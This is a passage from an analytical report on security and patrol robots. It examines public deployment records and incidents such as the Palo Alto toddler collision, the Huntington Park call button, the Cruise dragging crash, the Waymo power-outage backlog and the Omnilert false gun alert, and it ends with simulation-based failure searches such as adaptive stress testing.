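An alarm is useful only if the robot can respond to it with a better action. Ahmed and colleagues offer no method of recovery, and Ma and colleagues leave it to future work. The obvious fallback is to stop, which usually suits a slow wheeled robot in an open car park. On a stairway, a legged robot that cuts power to its motors could fall on someone, and one that stands still could block people trying to leave. A 420-pound K5 that stops in a fire exit is a serious obstacle. A robot that stops beside an injured person without calling anyone delays help.

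Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, propose a way to compare such risks for household robots. They assume that some failures are inevitable and ask how much harm one would do at each moment:

impact = probability of harmful contact if the robot fails × severity of that contact

Their formula adds this impact, summed over everything nearby, to the penalty for the movement itself. They tested the idea on a simulated arm that carried an object across a table, past fragile things (severity 10) and ordinary ones (severity 2). They ran each of four paths 60 times, with a 25% chance per run that the arm would drop the object.

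| Path | Movement cost | Predicted impact | Impact in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The formula selects path 2 because its predicted total of 1.710 is slightly lower than path 3's 1.722. But in the simulated runs, path 2 did 14 times as much harm as path 3 and required only 6% less movement. The predictions are based on how much objects overlap from above, so they may not account for an object that bounces or rolls. The simulated figures are also rough, since they come from around 15 drops per path. Still, the test shows that a sensible formula can lead to a bad choice if its probabilities are wrong.

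Nguyen and colleagues tested only dropped objects, but the same multiplication could help designers choose a fallback action. Suppose that during an evacuation, a robot has a 20% chance of tripping somebody if it stops on a stairway and a 5% chance if it continues to the next landing. If the severity is 10 in both cases, stopping has an impact of 2 and continuing 0.5. Real numbers would be as hard to agree on as the costs that set the threshold for calling a guard.

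A robot must recognize its surroundings to choose a fallback, but that recognition may have just failed. Staff can partly avoid this problem by marking stairways and exits on the patrol map in advance, so that the robot needs only its location to rule out stopping there. The map won't show an injured person, so the default elsewhere should probably include a call to the operator.

### How many robots an operator can help

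Suppose a firm has 20 robots, each of which asks for help three times an hour, and each request takes two minutes to answer. That is 120 minutes of work per hour, enough to fill all the time of two operators. In practice, two would not be enough, because requests arrive irregularly and operators cannot use quiet periods to answer future requests. The queue would tend to keep growing.

A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and requests of varying length, gives an average wait of 53 seconds with three operators and 10 seconds with four. But with four, each operator would be idle half the time, which a firm may not want to pay for.

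These averages assume that the robots ask for help independently. A street festival or a power cut could confuse all the robots at once, as happened to driverless taxis during a power cut in San Francisco. If all 20 robots ask at the same moment, two operators need 20 minutes to answer them, and the last two robots wait 18 minutes. With four operators, the last four robots wait 8 minutes.

The firm could make the robots ask less often, but then they would make more mistakes on their own. It could also answer the most urgent requests first, but the software would have to estimate urgency during the kind of event it handles worst. KnowNo's guarantee depends on the person always giving correct help, but an operator with 18 robots waiting is likely to make more errors. Each robot carries out its fallback action while it waits, so one that stops in a fire exit could block it for 18 minutes.

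## What service records and incidents show about robots on patrol

Outside the laboratory, evidence about patrol robots comes mostly from city contracts, press reports and manufacturers' statements. These show how long a programme lasted and what went wrong in public, but rarely what a robot's software detected or how often a robot handled something unexpected without trouble.

### Counting the deployments

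Journalists at Proof News searched news articles and contacted contract holders to find out what had happened to America's security robots. *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, which Proof News and 404 Media published jointly in August 2026, reports at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended. Knightscope won the most contracts and had most of the cancellations.

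Both numbers are minimums, and the first is probably much too low. Knightscope alone had 23 customers and 52 machines in June 2020, according to company figures quoted at the time by IPVM, a security industry trade publication. SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope deploys security robots at casino and international airport* (2024) reports that a single entertainment company had Knightscope robots at ten properties by September 2024. Of the 21 known deployments, 62% have ended, but counting the missing ones could lower that share, because local news is more likely to report a city cancelling a robot than a casino renewing its contract. If there were really 60 deployments and no others had ended, the share would be 22%.

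An ended contract doesn't show that the robot failed technically, because pilots have end dates, budgets run out, and residents object. New York's police gave up a Spot in 2021 after a public backlash and brought several back two years later, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. Neither decision is strong evidence of how well the robot worked. A renewed contract is also weak evidence that a robot handles surprises well, since the client may just want a visible camera on wheels. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that such robots are "more optics than results".

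Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI cannot handle the ambiguous situations that guards and police face every day, and that it can perform "miserably" outside its training data. The experiments with moved cameras and soft floors support her second point, but she was speaking generally and not diagnosing the 13 programmes.

Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, declined to answer questions about those programmes. He replied that neither technology nor people can do everything, "but the combination can be very powerful". The company bought a national security-guard firm, Event Risk, earlier in 2026, so it now sells both robots and guards. Li largely conceded Cummings's point about robots on their own, but he gave no figures to show that mixed teams do better than guards alone.

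### Why individual programmes ended

In Dublin, Ohio, a Knightscope K5 robot called DubBot patrolled a parking garage from 25 July 2025 until the city ended the pilot on 12 May 2026. It identified no crimes and contributed to no tickets or arrests, according to *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). A city spokeswoman said it "did not fully meet our operational needs". Dublin also paid for a second robot, meant for a park, but never deployed it. The pilot will have cost $67,548 after a refund the city expects from Knightscope.

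The city collected no other measures of performance, according to the Fox News columnist Knutsson, so the zeros are hard to interpret. A year without arrests could mean that the robot scared off every thief, that it missed every theft, or that no thieves came to the garage. Records of how often people pressed DubBot's emergency button, and what happened next, would have been more informative.

San Antonio's airport gave its K5 a narrower job. The city council voted 7–3 in February 2024 for a contract worth up to $109,000 over five years, and officials thought the robot could start within a month, according to KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound 'autonomous security robot'* (2024). But Knightscope did not announce the deployment until September, so it is unclear when the airport ran its one-month test.

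Under the plan, when a door alarm sounded in a secure area, the robot would drive to the door, photograph whoever had set off the alarm and send the picture to airport staff, according to PC Gamer. A fixed rule seems well suited to this job. The airport's director, Jesus Saenz, told the council that people set off door alarms every day by accident or misuse and that each alarm needs a response, San Antonio Report wrote.

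The robot could not carry out the rule reliably. An airport spokesperson told Proof News that it had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way, and that it did not respond efficiently when an alarm sounded. Knutsson adds that its camera had trouble focusing and that the live video and audio were unreliable. The airport decided against the first year's lease, which would have cost $21,000. The trial shows that a robot can fail to carry out a suitable rule in a controlled indoor space, but it gives little evidence of how the robot would have responded to a strange event at a door, because none of these accounts mentions one.

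New York's K5 robot had hardly any chance to fail on patrol. City officials said it would patrol the Times Square subway station from midnight to 6 a.m., filming passengers and giving them a button that connected them to a live representative. In practice, an officer often stood beside it, partly to protect it from vandals, and a security officer who worked there said he rarely saw it away from its charger. It also could not climb stairs. The trial lasted nearly six months and cost $12,250, Popular Science reports. The police said only that the robot had completed its pilot, and city leaders did not tell Proof News why they had let the trial lapse in 2024.

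Three robots from the Oregon company Daxbot patrolled a downtown parking garage in Salem, Oregon, for three months. They recorded number plates, photographed parking violations and shared data with police. The city said it had no more money for the pilot, which ended in April 2026, according to 404 Media. Complaints about the garage have fallen sharply since then, but a police sergeant could not say whether the patrols had a lasting effect or new traffic-calming devices caused the drop. Daxbot's robots also disappeared from IDEA Tempe, a mixed-use campus in Arizona, around March 2026. Neither the campus nor the company explained why.

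The robot Spot had clear technical faults in a Massachusetts State Police trial, but the police went on using robots of the same kind. The force's bomb squad borrowed a Spot from August to November 2019 and used it in tests and two incidents, according to WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics' Spot The Robot Dog* (2019), which drew on records that the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained. Troopers steered it by remote control to get pictures of suspicious objects and dangerous places.

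Gizmodo describes three faults from police emails obtained by the magazine OneZero. Spot went into "sit" mode while officers were trying to make it inspect a possible bomb. Another time it fell over after what the emails call "front leg panic", and on a steep slope it paced in place. Training in simulation probably did not cause these faults, because Boston Dynamics added the learned part of Spot's walking controller only in a later release. They do show that a human operator cannot fix every problem, since an officer can see that the robot has sat down and still be unable to make it continue.

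In March 2024, the same force sent a remotely controlled Spot into a house in Barnstable after someone there fired at police. Fortune's *Robot dog company celebrates its first shooting* (2024) quotes a statement that the robot was the only casualty. The risk of a fall on a slope was acceptable for that job because the alternative was sending in an officer.

### What robots decide in China and at the World Cup

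Chinese cities and the organisers of security at the 2026 World Cup put their robots in more contact with the public than bomb squads do, but left coercive decisions to people. The table shows how four deployments divided the work between robots and people.

| Deployment | What the machines do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, traffic robots | Detect listed violations, play reminders, make traffic gestures, move between preset positions | Penalties, and where to send the robots |
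| Shanghai, street-trading pilot | A drone system detects a violation, and a humanoid explains the rules and answers questions | What the situation requires, and enforcement |
| Bantian, foot patrols | Reportedly watch public spaces and collect images | Not clearly documented |
| Monterrey, robot dogs at the World Cup | Send live video and play voice commands | How to respond to the video; who chooses the commands is unclear |

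The limits on Hangzhou's robots are partly legal. Popa explains that Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment, so a robot that misidentifies a rider can at worst send a mistaken file to a person. This works well for the violations on the robot's list, which include missing helmets, passengers on e-bikes and vehicles over the stop line. An event that is not on the list may produce no file for an officer to review. The robots have an emergency function that connects people to the local police, but someone on the street has to use it.

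SUPCON says its 15 Hangzhou robots have given more than 170,000 warnings since May and helped to cut two kinds of violation by more than 40%. Reuters reported in AsiaOne that it could not verify either figure. The first figure works out at about 100 warnings per robot per day. If 5% of them were mistaken, the robots would have given 8,500 wrong warnings in less than four months. That error rate may be tolerable for polite reminders but not for fines, so the decision to leave penalties to officers matters more than the robots' accuracy.

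In the Shanghai pilot, a humanoid called Lingxi X2 had even less to decide. After a drone system detected a violation by a street-side merchant, officers assessed the scene and enforced the law, while the robot explained the regulations. This account comes from the robot's maker, AgiBot, as reported by the state-run Global Times. The robot could still give a merchant a wrong or badly timed explanation, but officers were there to correct it.

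The evidence from Bantian, in Shenzhen, is much weaker. NDTV Profit reproduces a social-media post that says the area's robots patrol autonomously, detect suspicious behaviour and respond to emergencies. The authorities describe the robots more modestly, as assistants. Neither account explains what the software may do when it detects something "suspicious".

In Monterrey, Mexico, four unarmed robot dogs sent live video to a command centre and could tell people through a loudspeaker to step back or drop something, according to Gulf News. No officer had to be present, but Gulf News did not report whether a person or a program chose the words. This matters if someone who does not step back is deaf or injured.

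The four dogs cost around $145,000 in total, or about $36,000 each. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) is about Spot, and the price in its headline is far higher, so the four dogs may well be a different make. What Boston Dynamics has published about Spot's training may therefore not apply to them.

### What the public record leaves out

No count of encounters is available for any of these programmes, so incident reports alone can't show how often an encounter leads to an injury. If two robots each injure one person in a year, but one passes 2,000 people and the other 2 million, the second robot's injury rate per encounter is a thousand times lower.

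In July 2016, Knightscope said that its robots had driven more than 25,000 miles in over 35,000 hours without a reported incident before one collided with a child (Crowe, 2016, *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). One injury in 35,000 hours gives only a very rough rate, statistically compatible with anything from one injury per 6,300 hours to one per 1.4 million. The boy's parents also said that a guard had told them of another child hurt days earlier. If that was true, the company's count of reported incidents was incomplete.

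Publicity makes some robot failures seem more common than they are and hides others. A robot that ends up in a fountain gets worldwide coverage, but the press doesn't report when one steers around a thousand pedestrians. A robot that drives past an unconscious person may also go unreported, because nobody notices what it failed to do.

Logs could settle many of the disputes, but outsiders seldom see them. In 2021, the journalist Todd Feathers asked the Massachusetts State Police for every report on their use of Spot. The correspondence, reproduced in *MSP Digidog reports* (Feathers, 2021), shows that the force released reports after many reminders but blacked out its description of an environment in which the robot may have difficulty. The force argued that releasing this information would endanger its preparedness in that environment. A bomb squad has a good reason to hide such a weakness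 from an armed suspect, but the secrecy also prevents other police forces and the public from learning where the robot is likely to fail.

No account of the incidents below records whether engineers had trained any part of the robot in a simulator. The incidents can therefore show how robots respond to surprises in public, but not whether simulation training made those responses better or worse.

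### The child at the shopping centre

On 7 July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. Everyone agrees that the boy touched the robot, fell and had minor injuries. Knightscope said that he ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him, and that he then ran backwards into its front and it stopped. His mother, Tiffany Teng, said that the robot hit his head, knocked him down, kept moving and ran over his right foot. She told KTVU that she had tried to push it back (*Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*).

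If Knightscope is right, the robot detected the boy and made a sensible decision but could not predict that he would reverse, so the fault would lie in its prediction and not in a rigid response rule. If Teng is right, the robot either failed to detect that it had hit him or detected it and kept going.

Knightscope disputes Teng's account that its robot rolled over a toddler's foot, because the robot registered no vibration alert or motor fault. This evidence would be convincing only if a toddler's foot under a 300-pound machine reliably triggered one or the other, and the company's statement mentions no test of that. Teng also said the robot's cameras might not have captured everything. 404 Media reports as fact that the robot rolled over the boy's foot, but whether it did remains unresolved.

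According to Knightscope's statement, the robot resumed its patrol once the adults had picked the boy up and the path was clear. This resembles a rigid rule, because the robot apparently needed only an empty path to continue, even if somebody had just been hurt. A human guard would have stayed to help and find out what had happened.

### The fountain

On 17 July 2017, a K5 nicknamed Steve fell into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington, DC. Knightscope examined the robot's data recorder and video and ran tests. Keating (2017) reports in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself* that the company concluded the robot had skidded on a "loose brick surface" after an algorithm failed to detect the uneven ground. The company ruled out rain and foul play, according to Pakistan Today's *Robot that dived into Washington, D.C., fountain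 not victim of 'foul play'*.

If this explanation is right, the robot's software did not detect the hazard, so it could not have chosen a badly matched response to it. Loose brick is also an ordinary condition that designers can foresee, and a wide forbidden strip around the water on the patrol map would have reduced the risk even with the same sensors.

The finding comes only from the manufacturer and doesn't identify who or what was steering. In a notice quoted by the security-software company Bitdefender, the property's managers had announced that the robot would first map the grounds so that it could become fully autonomous "in the upcoming days". A spokesperson for the managers told Vice that the robot was part of a pilot. If it was still mapping when it fell, the accident is weaker evidence of how it behaves on normal patrols.

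### The call button in Huntington Park

The clearest example of a robot's response not fitting the situation comes from Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, in 2019, although most of what is known comes from a single NBC News report. When a fight broke out beside a park, Cogo Guebara ran to a K5 robot marked "POLICE" and pressed its emergency button several times. The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its programmed route, pausing occasionally to ask people to keep the park clean, according to Gizmodo. Another witness phoned the police, and about fifteen minutes later an injured woman left on a stretcher.

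The robot evidently detected something in its path, but the rule that played the message apparently did not distinguish between someone who blocks a patrol by accident and someone who blocks the robot because she needs help. The message was reasonable only in the first case.

No help came mainly because the robot could not contact the police, rather than because of the rule. Guebara said that the button "just kept ringing", and its calls went to Knightscope, according to IFLScience. The police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC that the robot had no means of summoning officers, as Futurism's *The robot told the woman calling for help* reports. Even if the robot had correctly recognized the fight, it would have had nobody suitable to call. The designers of an emergency button must have anticipated emergencies, so the problem was an unfinished installation more than an unforeseen situation.

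The two faults need different repairs. Connecting the button to police dispatchers would have brought help. Making the robot stop its patrol whenever somebody pressed the button would only have kept it from telling Guebara to move. The reports do not establish whether the robot's cameras detected the fight or whether anyone at Knightscope heard the call.

### The bystander in Tempe

In Tempe, a Daxbot ordered a man to "leave the premises", and a video of him outwitting it later aired on *America's Funniest Home Videos*. The robot appears to have been following a rule to treat anyone in a certain place, or at a certain time, as a trespasser. A robot soon loses its authority if it gives a playful visitor the same order as a burglar.

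However, the public evidence is too limited to confirm that a rule was responsible. 404 Media's account does not establish whether the man was allowed to be there, what the robot detected, or whether a program or a remote operator chose the words. If an operator chose them, the robot's software made no decision about the man.

Adam Pioth, who posted the video, visited the robots often and noticed a change a few months before the article appeared. They used to shout that he was trespassing, but now they stopped, turned towards him and then moved on slowly. Somebody may have replaced the warning with a milder response, which would have made sense if most visitors were harmless but would have made the robots less useful against trespassers. Daxbot did not answer Proof News's questions, so the reason for the change is unknown.

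### The humanoid behind a pedestrian in Macau

In March 2026, a humanoid robot that an education centre was using for promotion frightened a 70-year-old woman in Macau. The incident is sometimes treated as a police-robot story because officers led the robot away. The robot was a Unitree G1, about 4 feet tall. The woman had stopped at about 9 p.m. to look at her phone. She turned round, found the robot standing close behind her and shouted at it. There was no physical contact, but she felt unwell and went to hospital for a check-up, according to Arora (2026).

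Accounts differ on how autonomous the robot was. Police said a 50-year-old man was operating it remotely as a test. A widely shared post described a man out for a walk with his robot, which suggests it was following him. The operator told the authorities that the robot had stopped because it could not get past the woman, which could mean either that he stopped it or that it reacted automatically to an obstacle.

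If the robot stopped automatically, the incident fits the account of rigid rules quite well. Stopping for an obstacle prevents a collision, but here the rule would have left the robot standing silently behind a woman at night, much as in the cases Zhu and colleagues imagined. If the operator stopped it, he simply misjudged how close a stranger would want a robot to be. The police treated the incident as the operator's mistake and warned him to be more careful.

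## What investigations of driverless cars and a gun-detecting camera add

Few police-robot incidents get a public technical investigation, so it is often impossible to tell whether a robot misclassified a scene or classified it correctly and then followed an unsuitable rule. Investigators have examined driverless cars and school security cameras more closely. Like patrol robots, these systems use learned software to classify a scene, and people or programs then follow a preset procedure. Three cases from 2023 to 2025 show how that combination can fail, though none shows that training in a simulator caused the failure.

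### A driverless taxi that pulled over with a woman beneath it

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. It then drove toward the roadside with her beneath it, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her (Fortune, 2024).

Most of the technical detail comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024) analysed both: a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, largely about who knew and said what, and a redacted 86-page study of the technical causes by the engineering consultants Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. That is a reason to be cautious about the firm's account of the companies' conduct, but less reason to doubt Exponent's findings, which are unflattering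 to Cruise's software.

Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before that car hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The taxi's sensors registered that collision, and the taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The report concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. After the taxi hit her, its software made its main error by classifying the collision as a side impact.

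That category led the taxi to pull over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor knock, because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. Here it served no purpose, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The software failed to recognise this because of a mapping error, although CarExpert reports that the error was not a leading cause.

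To respond better, the car needed to account for the chance that somebody was under it. Its software could have inferred the danger without detecting her there, because it had tracked a pedestrian just ahead, registered that another car had hit her, and then registered a collision of its own. A rule to stay put after any collision near a recently tracked pedestrian would have covered this case. If moving with someone underneath does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane, then by the threshold calculation used earlier for patrol alarms, the car should move only when it is at least 99.9% certain that nobody is there.

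Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes Cruise's explanation that a car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision, for example with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. The recall dealt with a situation engineers now knew about, so it is weaker evidence of how the cars would have responded to another unusual collision, such as one in which a cyclist's coat caught on the bumper.

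California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to Cruise, the company had failed to disclose in a meeting the morning after the crash that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. Fortune reports that Cruise had told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting her. Anyone who relied on that account would have recorded a correct emergency stop. Manufacturers' statements are often the only source on patrol-robot incidents, and they could have similar omissions.

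### Driverless taxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

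Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), attributes the problem more to a backlog of confirmation requests than to a failure to recognize dark traffic lights. The software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the software sometimes requests confirmation before it continues. With so many lights out at once, a spike in requests created the backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

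This is the same problem as 20 robots asking two operators for help at once, but on the scale of a city. Waymo does not give the number of requests, the number of staff who answered them or the length of the delays. Even if only a small share of crossings involved long waits, they could have caused serious trouble. One long wait for every 50 successful crossings, for example, would have left 140 cars standing at junctions during the day.

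A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and believes they were effective in smaller outages. Asking a person makes sense when one light fails on a quiet street, since a short wait may prevent a crash. During a large outage, each request also delays the answers to all the others, so cars wait much longer.

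To respond better, a car needed outside information, because its own cameras could not show that the outage covered much of the city or that the queue for help was long. It could then have gone ahead at a clearly empty junction, or pulled over to wait instead of stopping in a traffic lane. Police were also directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where drivers must follow the officer instead of the four-way-stop rule. Waymo's account does not cover how its cars responded to officers.

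During the outage, Waymo paused its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 had already taken.

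The software update reduces delays partly by relying less on human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often the checks prevented mistakes, and Waymo gives no figure. Dropping most of the checks would add little risk if people had corrected the car once in 100,000 requests, but a lot if they had corrected it once in 20.

### The snack bag at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only an empty Doritos bag, according to The Baltimore Banner. The incident began with an alert from Omnilert, a company whose software searches video from school security cameras for guns.

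*Omnilert Gun Detect* (Green, 2024), by the company's director of artificial intelligence, describes software with separate components that detect people, detect weapons, follow each object from frame to frame and classify the threat. Following an object over time helps reduce false alarms. Green also advises developers not to rely on a network's raw confidence scores.

Accounts differ on what the software detected. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident and concluded that the software had not reacted to the bag itself. The Baltimore Banner reports that it reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. Both explanations could be partly right, since Allen said he had put the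 empty bag in his pocket. Either way, the software classified something harmless as a possible gun.

People then had several chances to correct it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline of what followed.

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Issued the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department employee | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
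| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 | Police | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The school system's reviewers corrected the error within about two minutes, but police still came 17 minutes later. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in this way could cause someone to overlook the text message with the cancellation. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

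Under the school system's procedure, only the central safety office validates alerts and notifies the police, while principals receive alerts to stay informed. But a picture of an apparent gun looks like a reason to act, and nothing in the system prevented the principal from reporting it.

The police could also have caught the mistake. One of their employees had helped to cancel the alert, and ten of the 15 people who received it worked for the police department. Yet officers went to the school in response to a definite report of a person with a weapon, which was based on a doubtful image that three reviewers had rejected. The police defended their response, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Drawing guns was not appropriate for a boy with a snack bag, though it may have suited the report that the officers received.

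A better response required the cancellation to reach everyone who had seen the alert and to be impossible to miss, for instance by replacing the picture on every phone. A dispatcher could also have checked with the safety office before sending officers. Green describes an incident in which Omnilert stayed in contact with the dispatcher and officers learned that the weapon was probably a BB gun, which helped calm the situation. The company chose to publicize this example, but it shows that officers can receive doubts about an alarm along with the alarm itself.

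The changes afterwards mostly concerned staff. The school system retrained administrators and its police partners, and told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior safety or school officials. The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. He also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Changing the display is probably more reliable than training, provided the app makes cancellations obvious, because a principal in an apparent emergency may not remember a session from months before. The investigators could not verify that the original training had taken place as described because they received no attendance logs.

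The inspector general also warned that the school system loses control over an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. A late cancellation may therefore not affect officers already on their way.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete because a network can make more errors for one group without using race as an input, for example if it has more trouble separating a dark object from a dark hand. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would test this. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which is a question about the principal's judgment, not the detector.

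### Whether synthetic images trained the camera

Omnilert's statements about its training data conflict. Its chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Vice soon after the software launched in 2020 that the company had used Hollywood films, home-made clips of employees carrying real and toy guns, and video-game technology to simulate the first moments of hold-ups and shootings. In 2024 slides, Green claimed "100% organic training data", and Omnilert's *Organic AI Training Wins Everyday Over Synthetic and Hybrid Approaches* states that the system does not use synthetic data generation.

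The company may have changed its method between those statements. It could have discarded the simulated images before Baltimore County introduced the system in 2023, or kept a network partly trained on them. The public record does not show which, so there is no basis for blaming the Kenwood alert on simulated images.

Omnilert argues that such images have a reality gap of their own. Computer-drawn frames lack the flaws of real camera footage, and some developers train networks on images of guns with no hand holding them. Actors filmed against a green screen never pick up an object from the scene, so a network trained on them may raise a false alarm when somebody does. The argument is plausible, but Omnilert sells the alternative and gives no error rates to compare the methods. If Omnilert did train only on real footage, the Kenwood alert shows that doing so does not prevent false alarms about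 objects in people's hands either.

### What the failures say about overall safety

Like the patrol-robot incidents, these failures do not show how often a system fails. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of driverless operation and "a record of improving road safety", but its statement on the outage includes no crash rate. Mileage alone cannot support the safety claim, which requires comparing Waymo's injury crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same roads. A crash rate would also leave out the harm from a blocked junction, such as a delayed ambulance.

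Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles shows how widely the faulty software was used, but not how many people it injured, because the fault appeared only after certain collisions. NHTSA had been investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after receiving two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Those four reports also do not show how often such incidents happened.

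The figures for Omnilert are more informative. Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, The Baltimore Banner reports. If there had been 5,000 alerts from 7,000 cameras over 18 months, each camera would have produced about one every two years. Each camera can therefore rarely raise an alert even though more than 99% of alerts don't need the police, for the same reason that most of the trespasser alarms in the earlier example were false. Some of those alerts may have been correct, since reviewers might cancel one for a real gun on a police officer's belt. The figures also leave out any guns that the cameras missed.

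### What carries over to patrol robots

The Cruise crash is most relevant to what a patrol robot does after it touches somebody. According to Knightscope, the K5 that collided with a child in Palo Alto resumed its patrol once its path was clear. If a robot stayed where it was and called an operator after any contact with a person, it would not need to classify the collision correctly. Staying put would cause few problems in most places, although a robot in a fire exit might still have to move.

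Waymo's experience suggests that a firm should plan its staffing for a day when every robot requests help, rather than an average one. The firm could also have the robots report a shared cause, such as a power cut, so that an operator can answer many requests with one decision. The Kenwood case applies to any patrol robot that sends alerts to several people. If a controller cancels an intruder alert, any guard already responding to it also needs to know.

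Other features of these cases do not apply to patrol robots, which move much more slowly than cars. A K5 at its top speed of 3 miles an hour would take about four and a half seconds to travel the 20 feet that the Cruise car dragged the woman. That leaves more time to detect a problem and stop, though a heavy robot can still hurt someone at walking pace. Stopping is also usually safer on a footpath than in traffic.

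Drivers also have road rules for some unexpected situations. A dark traffic light has a standard response that other drivers know and expect, so a car that recognizes one has solved much of the problem. A robot has no comparable rule for a crying child or a man asleep in a loading yard, even if it recognizes them perfectly.

Patrol robots have also driven far less than driverless cars. Waymo's cars have driven 100 million miles, about 4,000 times as far as Knightscope's robots had driven by July 2016. The confirmation backlog became a citywide problem only after Waymo had driven most of those miles and come through smaller outages without serious trouble. A patrol firm whose robots have never all failed at once may not have run enough of them for long enough to see it happen.

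## Searching for failures in simulation before deployment

Waymo discovered during a real power cut how badly its confirmation checks could back up. Developers can look for such problems earlier by deliberately making things go wrong for a simulated robot. Replaying ordinary patrols is inefficient because a robot that is nearly ready for service rarely fails on them. If it mishandles one encounter in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random encounters has only a 9.5% chance of including a failure. A directed search can find failures that random tests miss. For example, the simulated ANYmal survived 1,000 random pushes but fell every time against a trained attacker.

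### How a failure search works

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review search methods for cars, aircraft and robots. These methods treat the robot's software as a black box. The tester changes the surroundings and observes the result, without having to understand the network's weights. For a patrol robot, a search could have four steps:

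1. Choose what may vary, such as a pedestrian's speed, the lighting and the errors in the distance sensor, and estimate how probable each value is.
2. Define failure so that a program can detect it. For aircraft, it might be coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another plane at the same moment. For a patrol robot, it might be touching a person.
3. Let an optimizer run the simulator repeatedly and adjust the conditions to bring the robot closer to failure. Among the sequences of events that cause one, it looks for the most probable.
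4. Group the failures by what the robot did wrong. If 480 of 500 collisions involve a child in the same blind spot, engineers have one main problem to fix, not 480.

Adaptive stress testing is a well-known method that uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, which chooses what happens at each moment of a simulation. The attacker's reward for each event is the logarithm of the event's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the attacker scores highest by finding the most probable failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied this method to a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft.

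Suppose a patrol robot could hit a child in two different sequences of events. The first requires glare (probability 0.1), a late sensor reading (0.2) and a child who turns round (0.5), for a combined probability of 0.01. The second requires a child to sprint at a speed that occurs once in 1,000 encounters. Their scores, the natural logarithms of these probabilities, are −4.6 and −6.9, so the search ranks the first higher, and engineers should probably fix it sooner.

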